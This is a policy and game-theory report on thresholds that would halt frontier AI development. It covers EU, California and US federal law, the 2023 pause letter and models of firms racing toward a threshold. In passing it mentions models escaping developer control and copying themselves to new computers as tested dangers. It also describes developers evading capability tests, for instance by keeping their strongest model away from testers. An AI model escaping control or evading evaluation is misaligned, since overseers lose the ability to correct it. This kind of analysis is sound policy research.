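# Thresholds that halt frontier AI development, and how developers behave near them

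## What a halting threshold is

A halting threshold is a rule that stops or suspends the development of frontier artificial intelligence once a measured quantity reaches a set level. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and a frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near that level. The usual American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Training is the long computation that adjusts a model's numerical parameters to fit data. Most proposals would stop training, and some would also stop the use or sale of finished models.

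Any halting rule has six parts, whether or not they are all spelled out. The first three are the quantity measured, the level that triggers a halt, and who does the measuring. The fourth is who must stop, which may be only the company that crossed the level or every company. The fifth is which activities must stop, which may be training, the use of a new model inside the company, or its release to the public. The sixth is the restart rule, which covers the conditions under which work may resume and who may resume first.

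The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, illustrates these parts. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses people across most fields and, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, would also pause advanced development. The quantity is the computing power used in training, and the level is 10^25 operations, which the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (train further for some purpose) a system above the level, or deploy one that had not yet been released. The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. After that, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies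 would need authorisation to develop such models and approval to deploy them, and the department would inspect the models itself. The restart therefore depends on how fast the government can hire staff and write rules, and a developer could not bring it forward by making its own model safer.

### What the rule measures

Proposals use three kinds of quantity: training compute, capability and estimated risk.

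Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which the EU's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Floating-point numbers are the format in which computers usually handle fractions and very large or small values. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25, while ten thousand such chips, working without any loss, would need just under twelve days. The 10^25 line in the Sanders and Casar bill is a compute threshold. A developer can conveniently work out the total before training starts, and Pinsent Masons notes that under the AI Act's recitals, companies are expected to know in advance that they will cross its threshold. But compute measures what goes into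 a model, and two models with the same total can differ a good deal in what they can do.

A capability evaluation measures a model's output by giving it tasks and recording how well it does them. For example, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 directs agencies led by the National Security Agency to build classified tests of cyber capabilities, and a model's results determine whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the government only asks the developer to take part in a voluntary review of up to 30 days before wider release, and requires no licence or preclearance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

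Estimated risk is the probability of some defined harm. A halting threshold could borrow its definition of harm from SB 53, California's law on frontier models, which covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than a billion dollars of damage, when a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. A risk-based threshold might stop development once the estimated chance of such an incident passed, say, one in ten thousand per month. That number is only an illustration, and SB 53 contains no such ceiling. Of the three quantities, estimated risk is the closest to what people worry about, but it is also the hardest to measure. An assessor has to combine test results with guesses about safeguards, users and attackers, so competent assessors can reach very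 different estimates.

### Whom a crossing stops

Suppose company A scores 90 on some capability measure and company B scores 80. Each gains five points a month, and the halting threshold is 100, so A will reach it in two months and B in four. What happens next depends on which of three types of rule is in force.

Under a *common halt*, all developers stop when any one of them crosses the threshold. Under an *individual cap*, each developer may advance to the threshold but must stop there. Under a *lone halt*, only the developer that crosses the threshold stops, while its rivals continue, even past the threshold if they can.

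| Rule | After two months | After four months | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common halt | A 100, B 90 | A 100, B 90 | A 100, B 90 |
| Individual cap | A 100, B 90 | A 100, B 100 | A 100, B 100 |
| Lone halt | A 100, B 90 | A 100, B 100 | A 100, B 110 |

The scores in all three cases are the same on the day A reaches the line, but they differ afterward. Under a common halt, A keeps its ten-point lead for as long as the halt lasts, and B has to stop at 90 even though it never came near the forbidden level. Under an individual cap, A's lead lasts two months, and then the companies are level. Under a lone halt, A loses its lead by the fourth month and is ten points behind by the sixth.

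A lone halt arises when a company binds itself, as several have in their published safety frameworks, or when a country binds only the companies on its own territory. A national rule can be a common halt within the country but a lone halt internationally. For example, an American statute that stopped every American developer at once would leave Chinese developers free to continue. Whether a halt is lone or common therefore depends on the rule's reach as much as on its wording. Draft treaties with a ceiling on training compute are intended to close that gap by extending an individual cap to every signatory.

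The Sanders and Casar pause is an individual cap within the United States, since each company could train only below 10^25 operations. The large companies' newest models almost certainly exceed that level already, so these companies would have to stop on the day the pause took effect. The only run-up would be the months beforehand when they expected the law.

### What the law contains in late 2026

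Most thresholds that legislators have actually enacted are duty thresholds. Crossing one brings obligations to report, test or publish, and development goes on.

The best-known compute threshold is in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, after that summer's amendments. If a model's training uses more than 10^25 FLOP in total, the law presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Its provider then has extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents, but Article 51 does not require anyone to stop training. The Commission can also decide to class a model this way based on its capabilities or impact, and it can amend the threshold as the technology changes.

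Elsewhere, the Act does give the Commission a discretionary power to stop a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for these models, may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks. It may call on independent experts and demand access, including to source code, and a provider that refuses can be fined. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, the Commission may request measures to reduce it. The European Commission's *Article 93* also lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the market. That article has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. A request to reduce a risk might conceivably affect a company's training runs, but the article does not list a halt to training among the measures. No numerical threshold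 triggers the process, so a model could exceed 10^25 FLOP a hundredfold and stay on sale as long as the Commission saw no reason to act.

California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text in the AGORA archive of AI legislation, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) towards the total. Developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, they must report to a suitable authority within 24 hours. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law does not give the state power to stop a training run or withdraw a model, and an analysis by the California Assembly called the bill's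 approach "very light-touch".

The clause of SB 53 that comes closest to a halt imposes a civil penalty on large developers that fail to comply with their own frameworks. A company that wrote a halting threshold into its framework and then ignored it would therefore be breaking the law. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which the duty begins. The company may also rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. This makes a self-imposed stop enforceable in principle, but a company could avoid it at little expense by paying the penalty or rewriting the framework.

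The US federal government has shown that it can stop the use of a model overnight without a published threshold. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, and Anthropic disabled both for every user. According to Anthropic, as reported by Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, the letter cited national security without explaining the concern in detail, and the company understood the concern to be a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The directive rested on export-control powers and suspended access, not training. It also differs from a halting threshold because developers cannot time their work around a limit that was not set in advance.

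As of early December 2026, no law in force in the European Union, in California or at the US federal level automatically halts development when a measured quantity reaches a set level. China seems to have no such law either, since the science magazine Nautilus wrote in late 2026 that the American and Chinese governments had both refused to slow AI through regulation. The accord that six technology chiefs signed with President Trump in September is voluntary. Bills and drafts are circulating in Congress, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on which ideas could end up in a final law. The Sanders and Casar bill was still in committee, and Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress meets in January, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reported.

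### From the 2023 letter to the conditional pause

The idea reached a wide public on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. More than 31,000 people have signed it. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly.

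The letter is incomplete as a halting rule because it specifies neither how to measure "powerful" nor who would do the measuring. A few days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested training compute as a proxy, so that the pause could apply to training runs above some total. The FAQ also suggests why the letter insisted on all key actors. According to it, the companies would themselves like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. No company would then have to halt alone, but no such pause followed.

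The letter asked for an unconditional pause, in which training beyond GPT-4 would stop regardless of the next model's test results. In the debate that year, support grew for a conditional pause, in which development stops only if a model fails a safety test. For example, testers might check whether a model can copy itself to new computers and keep running without human help. If it could reliably complete most of the steps, its developer would have to stop improving it until there was good evidence that the danger would not materialise.

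Much of the appeal is political, because people who think catastrophe is remote can still agree to stop if a test shows otherwise, and no company has to give up anything it is doing today. Safety researchers also get to study stronger models before development stops. However, a test may miss the danger, or a developer may influence the result. With either kind of pause, less cautious rivals may also catch up while the careful developers wait, and progress may leap ahead when the pause ends.

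Elements of the conditional design have since appeared in proposals from people who reject the word "pause". On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, it includes mandatory safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before advancing their models further. In the same text, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The two statements are compatible only for a company that meets the thresholds, because the proposal would halt development at a company that fails them.

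Conditional and unconditional pauses also differ in where they put the limit. GPT-4 already existed when the letter appeared, so its developer was at the limit from the first day. A conditional pause puts the limit somewhere ahead, and developers can see it coming for months or years. This could make them more careful or make them hurry. Company A, two months short of 100, could use the time to test its model and tighten its security, or it could cut both short to be sure of reaching 100 before B.

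## Why a developer may rush to a threshold, stop short of it or ignore it

Whether company A cuts its testing short depends on how much it would gain by reaching 100 before B and how much danger the hurry would add. A small model, made for this report, can compare the two. Its numbers are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and nobody has estimated them for real developers.

### Two firms and one last step

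Two equal firms, A and B, are working on the last step before the threshold. Each chooses to work carefully or fast without knowing the other's choice. The firm that arrives first gets a payoff W, and the other gets L. If both work at the same pace, each has an even chance of arriving first. If only one works fast, it arrives first with probability p, which is 0.8 in the examples unless stated otherwise. Careful work adds no risk of disaster, but each firm that works fast adds an independent chance d of a disaster that destroys both payoffs. The payoffs therefore survive with probability 1 − d if one firm works fast and (1 − d)² if both do.

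W and L stand for everything that follows from the order of arrival, such as sales, investment, staff and each firm's position during a halt. In this set-up, a halting rule changes only W and L.

If both firms are careful, each expects (W + L)/2. If A alone goes fast, it expects pW + (1 − p)L, multiplied by the chance 1 − d that no disaster happens. Going fast alone therefore pays when d is below

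d\* = 1 − (W + L) / (2(pW + (1 − p)L)).

Suppose a race has no halt and the loser can still catch up, so that W is 10 and L is 8. Two careful firms expect 9 each. If only one firm goes fast, it expects 9.6 as long as no disaster happens. It gains 0.6 by going fast but puts 9.6 at risk, so it breaks even when d, the chance of disaster, is 0.6/9.6, or about 6 per cent. Now suppose a common halt will freeze the lead as soon as one firm reaches the threshold, which lowers L to 6. The careful payoff is then 8 and the fast payoff 9.2, so the break-even chance rises to 13 per cent. If the winner takes everything and L is 0, the careful payoff is 5 and the fast payoff 8, and a firm would accept a chance of disaster of up to 37.5 per cent.

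The table below gives the expected payoffs under the common halt when d is 10 per cent, with A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 8.0, 8.0 | 6.1, 8.3 |
| A fast | 8.3, 6.1 | 6.5, 6.5 |

Firms A and B each do better by going fast, whatever the other does, so both go fast. Each then expects 6.5 instead of the 8 it would expect if neither went fast, and the chance of disaster is 19 per cent instead of zero. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even when neither firm misjudges the danger or is unusually reckless.

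This holds only if the firms treat a disaster as no worse than losing their own payoffs. Suppose a firm also counted 10 units of harm to other people, or to its owners' lives, as a loss to itself. The break-even chance under the common halt would then be 1.2/19.2, or about 6 per cent, which is where it stood without any halt. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on two firms that choose how fast to develop AI, likewise notes that restraint is easier to sustain if firms take any of society's losses into account. Legal liability or conscience might lead them to do so.

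### When each firm's choice depends on its guess about the other

So far A has been comparing its options against a careful rival. If A instead expects B to go fast, with W at 10 and L at 6, going fast as well gives A 8 × (1 − d)². Staying careful gives A 6.8 × (1 − d), because A then arrives first only one time in five. Going fast is therefore better for A when 8 × (1 − d) is more than 6.8, which is true when d is below 15 per cent.

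In an equilibrium, no firm can gain by changing only its own choice. Both firms going fast is an equilibrium up to 15 per cent, and both being careful is an equilibrium from 13 per cent upwards, so either outcome can hold between 13 and 15 per cent. At 14 per cent, for example, a firm with a careful rival gets 8 by being careful and 7.91 by going fast, while a firm with a fast rival gets 5.92 by going fast and 5.85 by being careful. Each firm does better in this range by matching its rival, so the outcome depends on what each believes the other will do.

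The band exists because a fast rival already puts part of the payoff at risk, so a firm has less to lose by being fast too. It is narrow here, and it depends on the two chances of disaster being independent. If they added up, so that two fast firms produced a chance of exactly 2d, both limits would be 13 per cent and there would be no band. With independent chances, the band widens as coming first matters more, and when L is 0 it runs from 37.5 to 60 per cent.

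A richer model has the same pattern, so it probably isn't just a product of this arithmetic. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm picks a speed at every moment, from a full pause to a flat-out race, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm has moved beyond a safety level that rises over time. Racing and pacing are both equilibria at intermediate levels of danger, but only pacing is at high levels. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) likewise describe a firm that, when risk is high, prefers to stop if and only if its rival does.

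### What each type of rule does to the prize

The three types of halting rule differ in what the firm that arrives second gets. The next table lists assumed payoffs for each type, and for two races without a halt. The last two columns give the highest d at which a firm does better by going fast, first against a careful rival and then against a fast one.

| Situation | W | L | Against a careful rival | Against a fast rival |
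|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual cap | 10 | 9 | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| No halt, loser can catch up | 10 | 8 | 6.3% | 6.7% |
| Common halt | 10 | 6 | 13.0% | 15.0% |
| No halt, winner takes all | 10 | 0 | 37.5% | 60.0% |
| Lone halt | 6 | 10 | never | never |

The model predicts that a common halt can cause a rush. At a d of 10 per cent, two firms that would have worked carefully in an open race where the loser could catch up both go fast, because the halt would turn a passing lead into a lasting one. The strength of this effect depends on the size of the lead that the halt freezes. If B in the earlier example had been at 99 instead of 90 when A crossed, the halt would have preserved a lead of one point, and L would be close to W unless first place brought something else, such as the sole right to sell a model at the permitted limit. The model fixes W and L regardless of the margin, so it probably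 overstates the rush between firms that are nearly level and expect to stay that way.

Under an individual cap, being first gives a firm only a few months of advantage. With L at 9, a firm would hurry only if the added chance of disaster were below about 3 per cent, half the figure for the open race. A cap should therefore weaken the rush, though it won't remove it if those few months are valuable.

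If only one firm halts, W drops below L. With W at 6 and L at 10, a firm that alone went fast would expect 6.8, even if speed carried no danger, compared with 8 for careful work. It would rather slow down. If its rival then arrived first four times out of five, the firm would expect 9.2.

A developer can avoid being first to the threshold by slowing down, which is the response a regulator would want. It can also hold its measured score at 99 while it improves everything that the measure leaves out, or it can put off the test, choose a lenient one or keep its strongest model away from the testers. The model predicts that a lone halt rewards firms for stopping short or for not being measured, but it doesn't predict which they will choose. The difference matters greatly for safety, because a firm that stops short doesn't have the dangerous capability, while a firm that avoids measurement has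 it without any record.

A developer that has bound itself while its rivals remain free can't hope to see a rival cross the threshold first and stop. It therefore has little reason to delay, but it is tempted to ignore the threshold once it gets there. Suppose stopping leaves it with 6 and carrying on would be worth 10. It then gains by carrying on unless it loses more than 4 through fines, lawsuits and lost trust. California's penalty for breaching a published framework is too small to matter much here, so most of the restraint would have to come from concern for its reputation.

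Firms may also discount a common halt that they don't expect the government to enforce. If each firm thinks there is an even chance of enforcement, L averages 7, halfway between 6 and 8, and the break-even chance is a little under 10 per cent. So a doubtful halt causes a smaller rush than a certain one, and a halt that nobody expects to be enforced doesn't change what developers do.

### The race that would happen anyway

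A rush to reach a halting threshold is a reason against it only if developers would have rushed less without it. In the model, whether they would have depends on d and on how they behave in the open race.

| Added chance d | No halt (W=10, L=8) | Common halt (W=10, L=6) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | both fast, 10% chance of disaster | both fast, 10% chance of disaster |
| 10% | both careful, none | both fast, 19% chance of disaster |
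| 20% | both careful, none | both careful, none |

The common halt makes the approach more dangerous only when d is between roughly 6 and 15 per cent. At 5 per cent the firms are already racing, so the halt makes this last step no more dangerous, and at 20 per cent neither firm would hurry under either regime.

If the open race is winner-take-all, the same rule with the same numbers prevents a rush instead of causing one. With L at 0 and d at 20 per cent, both firms go fast when there is no halt, and the chance of disaster is 36 per cent. A common halt stops the leader before its advantage becomes overwhelming, which raises L from 0 to 6 and makes both firms careful.

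Much of the disagreement about halting thresholds seems to come from different assumptions about this baseline, even among people who are right about the incentive. Someone who expects rivals to copy each advance within months will think that L is normally close to W and that a common halt would give developers something new to compete for. If they instead expect the leading AI system to speed up its own improvement, they will think that leads grow, that L is already low, and that a halt would remove most of the reason to hurry.

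As long as W stays at 10, a halt raises the danger on the approach only if it widens the gap between W and L. If the halt also lowers W, it can raise the danger without widening the gap, because each firm has less to lose in a disaster. With W at 8 and L at 6, the gap is 2, the same as in the open race with 10 and 8, but the break-even chance is 7.9 per cent instead of 6.3. The incentive to rush depends on the gap relative to the size of W and L, so a halt that cut both by the same proportion would leave it unchanged. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar separation on a larger scale, splitting the incentive to race into discounting, the hazard imposed on others and the contest for first place.

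The model also leaves out what happens beyond the line, though the main purpose of a halt is to avoid the danger there. Suppose that a common halt causes a rush with a 19 per cent chance of disaster, and that without it the firms would reach the line safely but then take further steps, each with a 5 per cent chance of disaster. The total chance would be 18.5 per cent after four such steps and 22.6 per cent after five. In this example the halt is worth the rush if it prevents at least five further steps, but not if it prevents only two before development restarts with no better safeguards.

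### When rivals know how close they are

The best-known formal model of a race to build dangerous AI, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal article 2016), treats the gap between first and second in much the same way. Any number of teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c minus s, so each unit of safety takes away a unit of progress, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the "enmity" between them. A disaster is worth 0 to all.

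Enmity (e) is the gap between W and L. With W scaled to 1, e is 0.2 for the open race with payoffs of 10 and 8, 0.4 for the common halt, and 1 for winner-take-all.

When every team can see every other team's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up would have to lower its own to s − Δ to overtake, so winning would be worth s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The two are equal when s is Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it. A leader that is 0.2 ahead can be completely safe when e is 0.2. If a common halt doubled e to 0.4, the same leader would choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster would be 50%. This result is harsher than any in the two-firm model. It follows from the assumption that a team can trade safety for speed in any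 amount, at a fixed rate, with no luck in who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues also varied what the teams know. With μ set at 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
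| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand. This is a problem for halting thresholds, because someone has to measure each developer's distance from the line, and if the results are published, the right-hand column applies to the industry. A team that can see a rival just behind it knows that a small sacrifice of safety would keep it ahead, which it couldn't tell without knowing their positions.

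The result is less worrying when luck also affects who wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalises the model so that a better performer is more likely to win but isn't certain to. How much more likely depends on what the paper calls decisiveness. Unless decisiveness is high, the race is less dangerous when capabilities are public than when each side knows only its own. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may find that they are close and cut corners, or that they are far apart and relax. The paper cites Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

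More decisive races are usually more dangerous in their model, and p has a similar role in the two-firm version. If going fast alone gave a firm only a 60 per cent chance of arriving first, the break-even chance under a common halt would drop from 13 to about 5 per cent. Decisiveness may well depend on what the threshold measures. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when it is clear how resources translate into success, for instance when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. A training-compute threshold would fit that description fairly well, since a developer with enough chips and money can be confident of reaching it. Those resources give a developer less control over when a model passes a difficult capability test.

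The size of the lead also affects whether rivals can settle a race between themselves. In *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 draft by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager whose title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the first state to reach a technological milestone gains and the other pays a cost, so the loser is worse off than if neither had reached it. If L is set at −5 in the two-firm model, the break-even chance against a careful rival rises to 64 per cent. Against a fast rival, a firm would hurry at any d, because holding back gives it an expected loss, while a disaster gives it zero.

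In the draft, the rivals can sometimes avoid such a race through a bargain in which the laggard gives up the dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When first place is worth a great deal, this works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is very close would rather try to win, and a leader that is far ahead has no reason to share. But the draft's milestone differs from a halting threshold because nobody knows where it is until somebody reaches it. If the threshold is published, both sides know when only one step remains, so they can make a final sprint, but they also have a deadline for reaching a deal.

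### How near the prize is

The models above have a single prize, but real developers also earn money along the way. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds in which teams share a modest benefit every round and a large prize at the end. A team that ignores safety works s times as fast and saves the cost of precautions, but it runs a risk r of a setback that wipes out its gains. In a simulated population of 100, teams tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more rather than calculate an equilibrium.

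When the end of the race is near, the final prize far outweighs the other payoffs. Two safe teams get half the prize each. Two unsafe teams also split it, but they finish s times sooner. Because the model counts payoffs per round, each gets s/2 times the prize, reduced by the risk of a setback, r. Teams do better if all work safely than if all work unsafely when r is above 1 − 1/s. If only one team is unsafe, it gets the whole prize at speed s, and its safe rival gets nothing. If a team is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival, it earns more by working safely only when r is above 1 − 1/(3s).

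Han and colleagues model a race in which teams that skip precautions work one and a half times as fast but risk a disaster. If that risk is above 78 per cent, teams learn to work safely on their own. Between 33 and 78 per cent, unsafe work spreads even though all teams would do better working safely. Below 33 per cent, all teams do better in the model by working fast, and Han and colleagues warn that safety rules would lower welfare.

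That warning follows from two assumptions. The first is that speed is valuable in itself in this model, because getting the same prize in fewer rounds counts as a higher payoff. In the two-firm model, by contrast, haste only changes who gets what. The second is that "welfare" means the average payoff of the racing teams. Even in versions where one team's setback affects others, those others are all in the race. The measure leaves out the public, which would suffer from an AI catastrophe without owning any of the prize. An industry may find a 30 per cent risk of a failed product worth taking, but that doesn't justify the same risk of a disaster that kills outsiders.

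The length of the race is the part of the model most relevant to halting thresholds. In the main examples, the prize is 10,000 and the benefit per round is 4. If the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, far more than the ordinary income. If it lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and the safe strategies take over because steady income matters more. A halting threshold could turn a long race into a short one by setting a nearer finish, but only if reaching it first carried a large reward. A common halt that locks in market positions might supply such a reward, while an individual cap would supply much less.

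### More than two firms

Extra competitors increase the danger in most of these models, though for different reasons. In the two-firm model, the risks from each firm accumulate. If adding firms didn't change each one's temptation to go fast, and all of them did so at a d of 8 per cent, the chance of disaster would be 15 per cent with two firms and 34 per cent with five. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster, but extra teams still increase the danger because each has a smaller chance of winning and therefore less to lose from winning unsafely. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. Extra teams can then reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field. In Han and colleagues' model, adding teams widens the range of conditions in which unsafe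 work spreads against the common interest, because one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research, examines how firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work, spend limited resources. In it, each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of getting to AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, a larger part goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

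The paper also identifies a critical number of firms, above which the expected value of achieving AGI changes from positive to negative for a firm. The firms race even then. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, gives Dziuda's explanation that a firm that stayed out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win. On this account, a chief executive can sincerely warn about the technology, ask for regulation of the whole industry and still spend billions on trying to achieve AGI first.

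Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI closer, but they raise the risk of doom only when there are more competitors than the critical number. With fewer competitors, they lower the risk, because firms can put them into safety as well as speed. A rule that limits resources could therefore reduce risk in a crowded market and increase it in a concentrated one. This result assumes that speed and safety draw on the same scarce budget, and it would weaken if a firm's bottleneck were time or trust in its test results.

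A company's commitment to caution does more good in the work of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues than in the two-firm model. According to UChicago Harris, rivals should respond to a credible commitment by slowing down themselves, which can leave everyone better off. In the two-firm model with a common halt and a d of 10 per cent, a firm does best to go fast even against a careful rival, so a firm that committed itself to careful work would be overtaken. Commitment helps only when d is between 13 and 15 per cent, where each firm wants to match the other. Caution can spread if speed is a matter of degree and each extra bit of it is worth less against a slower rival, but not if being careful mainly makes a firm easier to beat.

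### Whose haste causes the disaster

In the two-firm model, a firm has reason to slow down only because of the danger that its own haste adds. When A worked out its reply to a fast B, the chance that both firms would survive B's haste appeared on both sides of the comparison and cancelled. Fear of a rival's haste alone therefore gives a firm no reason to slow down.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is an extreme case of this. In its model of when to deploy AGI, the catastrophe term enters every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out of the condition that fixes the timing, and a larger catastrophe deters nobody. The same is true in the two-firm model if the chance of disaster doesn't depend on how carefully anyone works. Under the common halt, a firm with a careful rival would compare 9.2 for hurrying with 8 for taking care, both multiplied by the same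 chance of survival, and would always hurry.

Real cases presumably lie somewhere in between. Emery-Xu and colleagues studied races in which the eventual loser's conduct also affects safety, and found that the danger grows as the loser's influence increases relative to the winner's. Safety then resembles a public good, because both sides benefit from it and each would prefer that the other provide it.

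Developers' beliefs about where the danger comes from affect how they behave near a halting threshold. A company that thinks its own testing and security lower the chance of catastrophe has a reason not to skip them. If it thinks instead that the outcome depends on the technology itself, or on its least careful rival, it sees no added danger in skipping them, and even a small advantage from being first is enough to justify rushing to the threshold.

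## When rivals stop at a dangerous level without being forced

Some developers say they would stop without any law if their rivals did too. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor also paused. He answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask what would let such firms stop. In their model, the firms know how dangerous each level of capability is, and the threshold is the level at which they themselves prefer to stop, rather than one set by a government.

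### One more step against the risk of losing everything

In this model, two firms advance at the same fixed speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that has stopped can't start again. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens given that it hasn't happened yet, depends only on how far the more advanced firm has gone. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good, but if both stop before one happens, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built. Firms in the last section's two-firm model could hurry, but here they choose only how far to go.

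If a firm's rival has already stopped, the firm might still permanently raise its profit by 2 per cent with another month of development. If the hazard is 1 per cent a month, continuing multiplies the firm's value by 1.02 × 0.99, or about 1.01, so it continues. If the hazard is 3 per cent, the product is 1.02 × 0.97, or about 0.99, so it stops. The firm continues as long as the proportional gain from a further step exceeds the hazard rate. Its discount rate, which measures how much less it values later profits than earlier ones, doesn't change the decision because it affects both sides of the comparison equally.

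Suppose now that both firms are developing, and that the hazard rises as they advance, reaching 2 per cent in month 20. If A stops then, B sees it at once and stops too, because its gain from developing alone no longer outweighs the danger. If A continues, its best case is that B stands still, and even then the extra month isn't worthwhile. So neither firm goes past month 20. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this holds in every equilibrium as long as each firm can see the other stop. When stopping is visible, then, the frontier never passes the point where a firm would stop if it always believed, wrongly, that its rival was about to stop.

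The frontier also has a floor, which is the level a monopolist would reach. A monopolist here is a firm whose rival never left the starting line. The last firm still developing is level with its rival or ahead. The model assumes that a more advanced rival never lowers the percentage gain from a firm's own progress, so this last firm has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist. The two firms can't plan to stop together before the floor, because each would do better to continue alone after the other stopped. In one of the paper's examples, where progress lowers production costs, the floor is at 0.51 units of technology and the ceiling at 0.59, so competition adds little to what a monopolist would do.

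But both the floor and the ceiling can lie above the hazard at which the firms would jointly choose to stop. Suppose a month of progress by either firm raises its own profit by 2 per cent and lowers its rival's by 1 per cent. When they advance together, each gains only about 1 per cent a month, so both would like to stop when the hazard reaches 1 per cent. With constant effects like these, the floor and the ceiling coincide at 2 per cent, and the firms always continue until the hazard reaches that level. Between 1 and 2 per cent they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a compulsory common halt would make both better off. Above 2 per cent each wants to stop if the other does, and they need a way to see each other stop.

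### Slow news and doubtful rivals

A company can't instantly see that a rival has stopped training, so in the next version of the model, news of a stop arrives after a random delay. During that delay, the rival pulls ahead of the company that stopped first, and the disaster risk continues because the rival is still advancing. The company that stopped first benefits from stopping only when the rival notices and stops too.

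If the delay is long enough, it is no longer worth stopping first, and both firms racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. With constant effects, the critical average delay is

(hazard − own gain + rival's effect) / (discount rate × own gain).

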